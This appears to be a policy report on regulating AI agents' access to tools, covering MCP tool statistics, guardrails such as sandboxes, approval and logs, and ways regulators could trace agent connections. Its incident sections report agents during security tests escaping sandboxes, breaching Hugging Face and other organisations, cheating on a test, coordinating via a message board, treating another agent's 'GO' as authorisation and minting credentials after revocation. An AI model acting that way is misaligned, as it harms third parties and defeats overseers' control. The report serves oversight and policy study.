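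By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Servers offering general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those servers' downloads involved the ability to act.

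The direction of this change is more certain than its size. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the early percentages are based on few downloads. The AI Security Institute's summary of Stein's study gives a starting figure of 24%. Just 13 servers received 79% of the NPM downloads, and Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few popular servers could affect the results. Only 36% of published tools are action tools when they are not weighted by downloads.

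Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools, and servers for that work received 90% of downloads. The download figure probably overstates software's dominance, since programmers are the main users of NPM and PyPI. On Smithery, which also counts the use of remote servers, the share was about 80%.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. High-stakes occupations in finance had more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. In other high-stakes fields, tools usually handled the safer parts of a job, such as processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions.

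These scores are a poor guide to consequential access because they describe an occupation rather than an action. System C's code shell would probably get a medium score, since systems administrators use shells, but it could delete the wholesaler's customer database. Stein notes that agents have already deleted live databases by mistake.

The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of published tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payment servers seem to have kept pace with the rest of the market, so their growth is less alarming than it first appears.

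Stein graded payment access in four steps: viewing payment information, creating a request or link, paying through a company such as Stripe, and sending money directly, as a cryptocurrency wallet can. It isn't clear how many of the 1,578 servers can send money. Stein describes them in the text as able to execute payments, but in the chart caption as having "any tools for payments", which could include tools that only view an invoice. The count also misses some agents that can pay, such as one with a browser and a saved card, because Claude was instructed to exclude general computer-control tools that weren't designed for payments.

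AI systems now help write many of these tools. Stein looked for signs of AI help in each project's first month, such as a change credited to Claude Code, and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. These signs show that a programmer had help, not that an agent gave itself a new power. The true share may be higher, because code copied from a chatbot leaves no such record. If agents begin to make their own tools as needed, fewer will appear in public, and Stein accepts that the method would then stop being useful.

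### The trial with UK financial authorities

The AI Security Institute developed the monitor with the Bank of England. Stein describes tracking payment tools as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. One concern was that agents might make more cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and receive less regulatory oversight than ordinary payments. Another was that many agents might withdraw money from banks at the same time.

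Tracking public tools can reveal new kinds of access before surveys do. A server for a wallet from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website in mid-2025. When Stein compared these methods, surveys of regulated companies had not yet recorded such wallets.

Surveys can also cover private systems and identify which companies use them, but they are slow. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* relied on an adoption figure from 2024 while the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, carried out a new survey. AI companies' own records can also show actual use, but regulators need access to them, and the companies may not monitor the highest-stakes uses.

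Stein therefore recommends using the monitor to decide whom to interview and what data to request. This is sensible, but Stein gives no example of the Bank changing a decision because of the monitor. The Bank could see that developers had published a payment tool, but not that the wholesaler had connected one to System C.

The spread of payment tools is also weak evidence of how often agents make payments. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the payments. Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that both could change as companies automated more of the process. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents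 in payments and financial markets.

Companies are also developing payment channels that a count of MCP servers may miss. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) describes three new protocols that would let agents go through an online checkout and authenticate a card. Stein suggests looking for traces of such protocols in future monitoring.

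### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic directly examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, taking into account the surrounding instructions and conversation. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm.

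Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. So at least 27% of the sampled calls, or about 270,000, probably had no person involved. A person may still have checked some of the results later, in a part of the customer's software that Anthropic couldn't see.

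Human involvement can also mean no more than clicking "approve" without reading. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI systems in real workplaces. Anthropic found that 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and published average scores for some of the groups with the highest risk or autonomy:

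| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting software fixes onto live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

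Some of these actions may not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's trades went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so its data could miss rare and dangerous uses. The scores work better for comparing actions than for setting a legal limit. Claude rated cryptocurrency trading as less risky than repairing a website, but a law covering large payments might still apply to the trades.

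Software made up a smaller share of this sample than of Stein's downloads. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is too strong, since about half of the calls fell outside software engineering.

Anthropic couldn't link API calls to one another, so it used Claude Code to study how long an agent works without stopping. The median turn, measured from a user's request to Claude's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users let Claude take every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

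The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this suggests that they watched the work and stepped in when necessary, but notes that they may have been attempting harder tasks. These figures predate Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August 2026, so they probably overstate how often people approve actions now.

### Why the findings differ

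Suppose the wholesaler installs an MCP server with one tool that reads invoices and another that pays them. Stein's method would count one use of each, so action tools would make up 50% of use. If System C then read invoices 992 times and made eight payments, it would also be correct to say that payments made up 0.8% of its calls.

The two studies also measured different kinds of action. Stein counted any change to something outside the agent, including an edit that a programmer can undo in seconds, while Anthropic's 0.8% covered only actions that appeared irreversible. Anthropic's sampling widened the gap by giving long programming jobs more weight than short jobs with serious effects. A coding agent may make hundreds of small file edits for every email another agent sends.

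The two studies' data overlapped only partly. Stein counted public tools that could work with many companies' models but couldn't see the private tools that businesses build for themselves. Anthropic saw calls to private tools, but only from customers using Claude.

Stein's approach is closer to what an access-based rule would need, because System C has the power to pay for things even in a week when it buys nothing. Anthropic's figures are more useful for estimating how often agents use such powers.

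### How many systems would a threshold cover?

Neither study gives the share of agents that a law would cover, but their figures allow some rough estimates. The estimates in the last column involve a good deal of guesswork:

| Threshold | Closest available figure | Share of agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool that can change something | 58% of MCP servers offer one | Probably more than 90% |
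| Any browser, shell or similar tool | 50% of recent downloads | Half or more |
| Any payment tool | 8% of MCP servers offer one | Perhaps 3% to 15% |
| At least one irreversible action | 0.8% of tool calls | Anywhere from under 1% to over half |

The broadest threshold would exempt very few agents. Of Stein's 19,388 servers, 11,174 offered at least one action tool. An agent connected to three servers picked at random would have an action tool about 92% of the time (1 − 0.424³). People don't choose servers at random, but popular servers are more likely to offer action tools, and many coding agents have a built-in shell.

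A threshold limited to payment tools would cover far fewer agents. All business and finance servers together received only 5% of downloads. If an agent used three servers, each with a 5% chance of offering payments, it would have about a 14% chance of being able to pay. The true figure could be much lower, since many business tools don't involve payments and some payment tools only display invoices.

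The previous section's sample definition would cover many browsers and shells as well as payments. The law could cover half of all agents or more if officials treated every such tool as consequential, but far fewer if companies could show that most of their shells ran in sandboxes without passwords. The number of notices would therefore probably depend more on how the law treats general-purpose tools than on whether it sets the payment limit at $1,000 or $2,000.

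Anthropic's 0.8% is the share of calls that were irreversible actions, so it doesn't show what share of agents would meet a narrow threshold. Suppose every agent made 100 calls. The share of agents taking at least one irreversible action would be 0.8% if a few agents took all of these actions and did nothing else, but about 55% if the actions were spread evenly and independently across agents (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Anthropic can't tell which case is closer to the truth without a way to connect calls to particular agents.

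Public records also omit most of the details that determine an agent's access, such as its passwords and spending limits. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that an MCP server on a person's computer runs with that person's account permissions. The same file tool could reach much more on an administrator's laptop than on a trainee's, but Stein's count would count both the same way. *Detecting Shadow AI* appeared in November 2026 and still used Stein's figures, which end in February.

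*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described the use of tools. But even a complete list of tool calls wouldn't show who authorised each call or whether anyone checked the result. A regulator would need to get that information from the companies that run the agents.

A survey could collect some of the information on how much access agents have. Stein cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 people working on agents, which found that 68% of deployers typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A regulator could ask deployers how many steps they allow, how much each agent can spend, and which live systems it can log in to.

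## Which guardrails could be required, and have they held?

System C, the wholesaler's agent for maintaining servers and buying supplies, already has most of the guardrails that legislators have proposed. The payment company caps the agent's spending, an administrator approves larger payments and deletions and can revoke the agent's credentials, and a separate log records what the agent does. A statute could require all of these guardrails, but each works only if the agent can't get around it and someone responds to warnings. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

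| Guardrail | How it works | Who can install it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Runs the agent's code on a separate machine with few or no outside connections | Agent builder, deployer or cloud host | The agent loses data and services it may need |
| Minimum credentials | Give each login only the rights the task requires | Deployer, within the options the tool provider offers | Staff time to work out the rights and update them |
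| Human approval | Holds an action until a person accepts it | Agent builder, deployer or tool provider | Delay and tired reviewers |
| Spending and rate limits | Cap the money spent or the actions taken in a period | Tool provider or deployer | Legitimate work stops at the cap |
| Action log | Records every tool call and its result where the agent can't edit them | Agent builder or deployer; tool provider for its own service | Storage, privacy risks and staff to read it |
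| Shutdown | Stops the agent and revokes its credentials | Whoever runs the agent or holds the accounts | Interrupted work |

### Isolation and minimum credentials

A sandbox keeps an agent's code away from other systems, while a restricted login limits what the agent can do in the systems it reaches. Neither depends on the agent's judgement. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that deleted a live database at Replit, an online programming service, while nobody was meant to change the code. The agent had misunderstood some empty inputs, but a read-only login would still have prevented the deletion.

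Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to apply this principle to MCP servers, which often run with all the rights of the person who installed them. Under AgentBound, each server comes with a list of the permissions it needs, much as a smartphone app does, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The server starts with no access, inside a sealed compartment on the computer. The user then approves specific access, such as which folder it may read or which website it may contact, and the compartment blocks everything else.

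Researchers used an AI system to write permission lists for 296 popular servers. About 83% needed to connect to the internet and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. This combination lets a system leak confidential information, and a yes-or-no permission for each would do little to prevent it. Limiting the server to one folder and one website would help much more.

The paper's headline figure, that 80.9% of the lists were correct, is based on only 21 final answers. The researchers sent lists to the developers of 96 servers. Of these, 17 accepted the list, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 didn't reply.

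In a more detailed check, the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and the AI's lists matched theirs on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. This figure somewhat overstates the AI's accuracy, because most servers need only a few of the 17 possible permissions and every permission correctly left out counts as a match. Twenty of the AI's 48 lists contained at least one error. Most errors left out a permission the server needed, which would make a tool fail. Only six granted a permission the server didn't need, which is more dangerous.

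These limits add little expense or delay. The researchers took about 20 minutes to write each list by hand, and generating one with AI cost about 17 cents. AgentBound added a few tenths of a second when a server started and less than a thousandth of a second to each later operation. A company could hardly claim that a duty to restrict its MCP servers was too expensive. However, the prototype gives fine-grained control only over files, stored settings and network connections.

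AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to reach something outside a server's permissions. It couldn't stop a tampered server that instructed the model to send cryptocurrency to the wrong recipient, because the payment went through a tool the agent had permission to use. System C could pay a fraudulent supplier in the same way. The tests used only a few malicious servers, one of which the researchers wrote, so the results show which kinds of attack AgentBound can block but not how often it would block them in practice.

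An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. In an engineering post about Claude Code's automated safety check, Anthropic lists this as one way an agent can exceed its authority, and says it is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving. The wholesaler could restrict System C's own login perfectly and still leave the customer database exposed through passwords stored on two of its servers. A legal duty to use minimum credentials would need to cover any password the agent can reach, not only those the company issued to it.

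### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit caps the cost of mistakes but doesn't prevent them. System C can spend $10,000 a week, so the most it can lose is $10,000 for each week before someone notices. If the finance department checks the account once a month, the loss could exceed $40,000. A statute that set a spending limit would therefore also need to specify how often someone must check the account.

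The payment company is the best place to enforce the limit, because a fault in the agent or in the wholesaler's software can't raise it. The payment company can also refuse payments to anyone not on the list of approved suppliers. A list like that would have stopped the redirected cryptocurrency payment in the AgentBound tests, if the agent couldn't add recipients to it.

Rate limits give people time to react. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend as they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. If the agents had acted more slowly, Hugging Face's staff would have had longer to notice the intrusion before it spread. But limiting each agent does little when many agents share the work, so a rule would have to cap their combined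 activity.

A rate limit also doesn't stop a single command from deleting a database, and it could delay recovery when System C may need to run hundreds of commands to restore a failed server. The wholesaler could set a low limit for nights and weekends and let the duty administrator raise it.

### Should a law require human approval?

People often approve an AI system's suggestions with little thought. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn of this "rubber-stamping" in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Microsoft-funded study from Queen Mary University of London. They argue that a company can't rely on policies for reviewing an agent's decisions, because the agent chooses its own way to reach a goal and may do something nobody expected. They say the company must use technical means to keep the agent's decisions within the range the company intended.

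The argument is convincing for System C, where a cap at the payment company will hold even if the administrator is careless. It is weaker as a statement of existing law. Reed and colleagues support it with two data-protection cases, one about Snap's chatbot and one about H&M's profiling of employees, and neither concerned an agent that could spend money or run code.

In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather they focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when necessary. It bases this on the behaviour of experienced Claude Code users, who approve fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupt the agent more often.

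The interruptions are weaker evidence of good supervision than they seem. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or correct something (32%), or because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%). Others had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is directly about preventing damage. A user who stops an agent because it is slow is at least watching it, but might not recognise a harmful command.

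Anthropic also found that its staff stepped in less often, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that skilled users can supervise less closely and still get good results. But the success rate relies on Claude's assessments of its own work, and success at a programming task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

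Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells agents that are more useful when they don't keep stopping. Its evidence also comes mostly from software, a limitation it acknowledges. Programmers can test an agent's work before they release it. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a bank transfer to the wrong person is hard to catch by testing in advance.

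Anthropic's advice fits what security specialists call approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. A better test would be to insert requests that reviewers should refuse and count how many they approve. A regulator could ask companies that rely on human approval for large payments to provide such test results.

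It is hard to keep reviewing requests carefully when few are harmful. If one in 1,000 of System C's requests is harmful, an administrator who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and may go months without learning that the habit is dangerous. Careful review is even harder when events come quickly. The 17,000 events that Hugging Face reconstructed amount to about one every ten seconds, day and night, for a weekend.

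Anthropic's position and that of Reed and colleagues are closer than they first appear. Reed and colleagues want firm limits on what an agent can do, while Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every step within those limits. Both want people to monitor agents, and Reed and colleagues suggest that reviewers might have the authority to suspend an agent. A law could require the payment company to enforce System C's spending limit and require a person's approval only for the first payment to a new supplier. Anthropic's data doesn't show that such a narrow rule would fail.

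Guardrails differ mainly in how far they rely on someone stepping in later. That is usually enough for a programmer editing files, who can undo the change, but not for a completed bank transfer. The law should therefore require prior approval for a short list of actions that are hard to reverse, and let companies decide how to supervise the rest.

Software can also do some of the approving. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, replaces approval prompts with an automated check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, based on a later test on records of the breach. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. That is a large improvement, but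 a company that runs enough agents can't rely on it alone. If 10,000 of every 100,000 runs went wrong without these protections, about 100 still would with them.

Designers of an approval step also have to ensure that only an authorised person can approve actions. During the Hugging Face breach, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on the agents' shared message board. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

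### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had intended these agents to have very little access. They worked in sandboxes, many without an internet connection, and most of the agents were meant to work alone. They could install software from a package service, a store of ready-made programs that OpenAI hosted on its own network. The service could download programs from the internet, but OpenAI didn't intend it to give the agents any wider access.

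The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do. The agents got past the sandbox's limits and shared what they learned. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a user's account at another service and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

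The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the breach didn't affect its customers' data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but kept going because they believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

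OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training, for example when an agent copied the program it was meant to recreate. It now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. That should reduce the agents' incentive to look for a way out, but it works by changing their tendencies, which are hard for outsiders to verify.

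Several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to the agents and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the package service fails |
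| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The authorities heard about the breach from the victim, Hugging Face, which had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible five days later. In its August account, OpenAI says it notified Hugging Face and the public but gives no date for notifying a government agency. In the week the account appeared, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states'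 attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give a developer seven days to report a model's attempt to gain unauthorised access. Had that period begun when OpenAI's team saw the agents on the internet in late May, the report would have been due in early June, about five weeks before the breach. Had it begun with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 4 July. But had it begun only when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the government would have received the report after the public already knew.

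The bill's deadline depends on what the developer "knew" or reasonably believed. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the incident on 5 July didn't realise that the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen them do so in May. A statute could solve this problem by treating the developer as knowing whatever is known by any employee responsible for running or monitoring a model. Companies would then have a strong reason to pass warnings on quickly, but they might also send regulators a lot of false alarms.

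### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for Anthropic.

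The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic didn't know about them for about three months, so no deadline for reporting known incidents could have made it tell the authorities during that time.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. At that rate, a company that tested an agent 10,000 times would have about a 65% chance of seeing no incident. The calculation treats all the runs as alike, which they weren't, but it shows why tests without an incident are limited evidence that an agent will stay within its declared access.

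Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern. By late August, Meta had also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't confined to two companies. Still, all these cases came from testing by AI developers. Ordinary businesses rarely instruct an agent to find security flaws and are less likely to run one with its usual safeguards off.

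### Logs and the power to stop

Anthropic had the evidence in its test transcripts from April onwards but didn't look for it until late July. During those months, it would have complied with a law that only required companies to keep logs. The law would also need to require that a person or software check the logs soon enough to act on them.

OpenAI had software that could do this. The software monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI had used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. But OpenAI hadn't switched it on for the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company responsible is making this claim in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

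Even so, a day's warning is much less than the six weeks OpenAI's staff already had. Better monitoring wouldn't have helped if the people on call had again decided to let the test continue. OpenAI has since set rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests.

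The 30-minute rule is a good model for legislation because it settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. A company could apply it to System C with fairly little disruption. If the log showed commands that nobody could explain, the duty administrator would have half an hour to find the reason and would suspend the agent if they couldn't. The wholesaler would miss some server maintenance because of false alarms. A hospital or power company might not be able to accept the same interruption, so regulators would need to let such organisations switch to a backup system or restrict the agent instead of stopping it.

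Logs of actions deserve more trust than a model's account of its reasons. Reed and colleagues point out that a model can give a plausible explanation of a decision that need not reflect how the model reached it. The payment company's record shows where the money went, regardless of what the agent wrote. Chain-of-thought monitoring is still worth having because it may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it.

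The agents' access to OpenAI's monitoring credentials shows why the log has to be out of reach too. System C's log is separate and the agent can't edit it directly, but this would offer little protection if one of the 14 servers held an administrator's password for the logging system.

Liability may discourage companies from monitoring closely. Reed and colleagues argue that thorough monitoring creates evidence that a company knew about a problem, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance. Anthropic chose to search its records and publish what it found, but a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A duty to notify needs to come with a duty to monitor, or it will fall most heavily on the most careful companies.

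Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. On 19 July another OpenAI model, in a separate run, found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt its package service, but agents were back on the internet within the day. If System C had copied the database password somewhere, the password would still work after the administrator revoked the system's two official credentials.

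A shutdown duty should therefore require the company to change every password the agent could have reached. That takes much longer than stopping the agent, and the company can do it only if it knows which ones they are. The same applies to a government order to shut down an agent. CISA's power to suspend an agent under the Autonomy Passport would stop the agent's software, and trading firms' kill switches cancel an algorithm's orders, but neither would close an account that someone had already opened with a stolen password.

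A developer may need to withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that led the attack, which it could do because it had never released them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no recall order can retrieve the copies, and protection then depends on whoever controls the tools and accounts the model could use.

### What declared access can tell a regulator

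Suppose OpenAI had been required to file a notice of these agents' access in early May. It could honestly have listed a sandbox and a package service, with no internet connection for most tasks. By the end of the month the notice would have been wrong, even though nobody had changed a tool, a credential or a setting. A rule that required a new filing only when a company granted more access would not have required one here.

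The notice might still have been useful if it had required OpenAI to list what else the agents could reach. OpenAI knew that its package service could connect to the internet, and writing that down would have made the service an obvious place to test the sandbox. That might not have been enough, because OpenAI had already tested the sandbox, and the agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service.

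The Anthropic incidents also show how knowledge of a danger can be split between companies. Anthropic knew what its models could do, while Irregular ran the environment from which they reached the internet. Reed and colleagues describe the same problem in commercial AI systems, where the developer knows a model's weaknesses, the customer knows how it will use the model, and confidentiality keeps them from telling each other. A notice filed by one company could accurately report everything that company knew and still miss the danger. When two companies share control of an agent's environment, a statute should require each to confirm its part of the notice.

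Declaring access is still useful for ordinary agents. Most of the wholesaler's risk comes from access it has granted, such as the payment account, or has overlooked, such as the two passwords. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved highly capable models working on security tasks, and only a tiny fraction of the runs Anthropic reviewed led to a breach. A regulator could reasonably accept a plain declaration for an agent with a few narrow tools. For a highly capable model with a code shell, it should ask for evidence that someone has tried to get past the limits with a model of similar ability, and for a new test when the company upgrades the model.

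The form could distinguish limits that another company enforces from limits that hold only if the agent doesn't find a way around them. The payment company enforces System C's $10,000 weekly cap and can confirm it. The statement that System C has no login for the backup system is less secure, because the agent might find one. The wholesaler should have to say who last checked that statement, and report within a few days if it turns out to be wrong, even if no harm has followed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to file a correction in late May, when it had seen only that agents were using an internet connection they weren't meant to have.

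## How could a regulator tell which systems are connected to which tools?

A regulator that collects notices learns only about the companies that file them. Suppose the wholesaler gives System C access to its payment account and code shell and tells nobody. Several other companies would still hold some evidence of the connection. The model developer receives the agent's requests, for example, and the payment company processes the agent's payments. But each company sees only its part, and none has much reason to compare records with the others.

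### Why connections are hard to see

The model developer has only some of the information a regulator would need. An agent's software normally sends the model a list of tools with each request, but the requests arrive separately, and Anthropic couldn't link them to particular agents when it studied its own customers' tool calls. The list also gives little more than a name and a description for each tool. A tool called "pay supplier" might move real money or belong to a test with dummy payments, and the list doesn't show the account's spending limit or whether a person must approve each payment.

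Customers also add tools after a product's release. Of the 30 prominent agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 20 can connect to tools through MCP. A customer can often connect such an agent to a server that no public directory would list, such as one that an employee wrote last week and that runs only on the company's own network.

Some agents never contact a model developer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download this "open-weight" model and run it on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that someone could also build an agent from several companies' systems, each too minor on its own to justify monitoring.

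An agent can also pass work to another agent or call a copy of itself. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had no method to determine when an agent had created another. A regulator that found System C might therefore miss a second agent that held the payment credentials.

People make these connections harder to trace by sharing their passwords with agents, which NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls a common pattern. If System C logs in as the finance manager, the payment company's records will show only the finance manager's account. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that such records don't show whether the employee or an agent took the action.

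### Five places to look

A model developer could search the tool lists its customers send for shells and payment tools, then tell a regulator how many customers use each kind. This count would include private tools, which public directories omit. It would miss every agent that runs on another company's model and whatever the customer's own software decides, such as which actions need approval.

The loss of privacy could be large, because an agent's requests may contain contracts, staff emails or medical records. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents replace people in many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Some cloud companies promise business customers not to keep records of their requests, though when Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's version of this promise still let it hold records for 72 hours. A developer could respect such a promise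 by scanning each request as it arrives and storing only a running total.

A cloud host sees who rents its machines and how much computing they use. Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts could look for very large deployments of agents and ask those customers to prove that they have monitoring in place. A host might notice a customer running 50,000 agents, but it would be unlikely to notice System C, which is a single agent. Chan and colleagues say that because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A host with poor security could also leak what it learned.

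A tool provider has the most direct evidence, because it carries out the action. The payment company knows the amount, recipient and credentials for every payment System C makes. It doesn't know about System C's shell access, and it may not know that an agent is involved. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that access tokens, which let software use an account without its password, could help investigators trace an incident. An IP address could help too, but it may not reliably single out one agent.

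The loss of privacy depends on the tool. A bank already keeps payment records, so marking the payments made by agents would reveal little more. An email company might have to read messages to work out which ones came from agents.

Public directories are the least intrusive source, since people chose to publish what is in them. Stein's monitoring of MCP servers shows which tools exist and roughly how popular they are. Download records from one library of packaged code also show where the tools are used. About half of use was in the United States, a fifth in Western Europe and a twentieth in China, though the library serves mainly Western users. A regulator could learn from this that American companies were installing payment tools, but not which companies.

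Some directories list agents instead of tools. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) studies Agentverse, a platform whose public register held more than 36,000 agents early in 2026. Each entry gives the agent's address, the protocols it supports and some information about its capabilities. Registration is open to anyone but voluntary, so the register is a poor way to find companies that want to avoid notice. It is also awkward to search because the platform's search tool returns at most 10,000 entries.

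The last place to look is the software that runs the agent. It holds the full list of tools and can record every call, so it is the only source that could show that System C has both a shell and a payment account. But the company the regulator wants to check controls that software. NIST adds that when employees run agents on their own computers, even their employer struggles to keep a central list of those agents. A complete log would contain everything the agent had read, which is a good reason to leave it with the company unless an investigator needs it.

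### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three ways to make agents easier to see. The first is an agent identifier, a label or credential that shows others that an agent is acting and may also show which one. Designers must decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it and whether it is unique to one agent. System C's identifier might accompany each payment request, be visible to the payment company and the supplier, and be unique to System C.

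An identifier can lead to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card could describe the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, its purpose, and the people and companies behind it. In their example, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator takes the identifier from a transaction, finds the matching card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

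A card with an accurate list of tools would include much of what is in the specimen notice for System C. But the identifier does not ensure that the list is accurate. If the wholesaler left the shell off the card, the payment company would have no way to notice.

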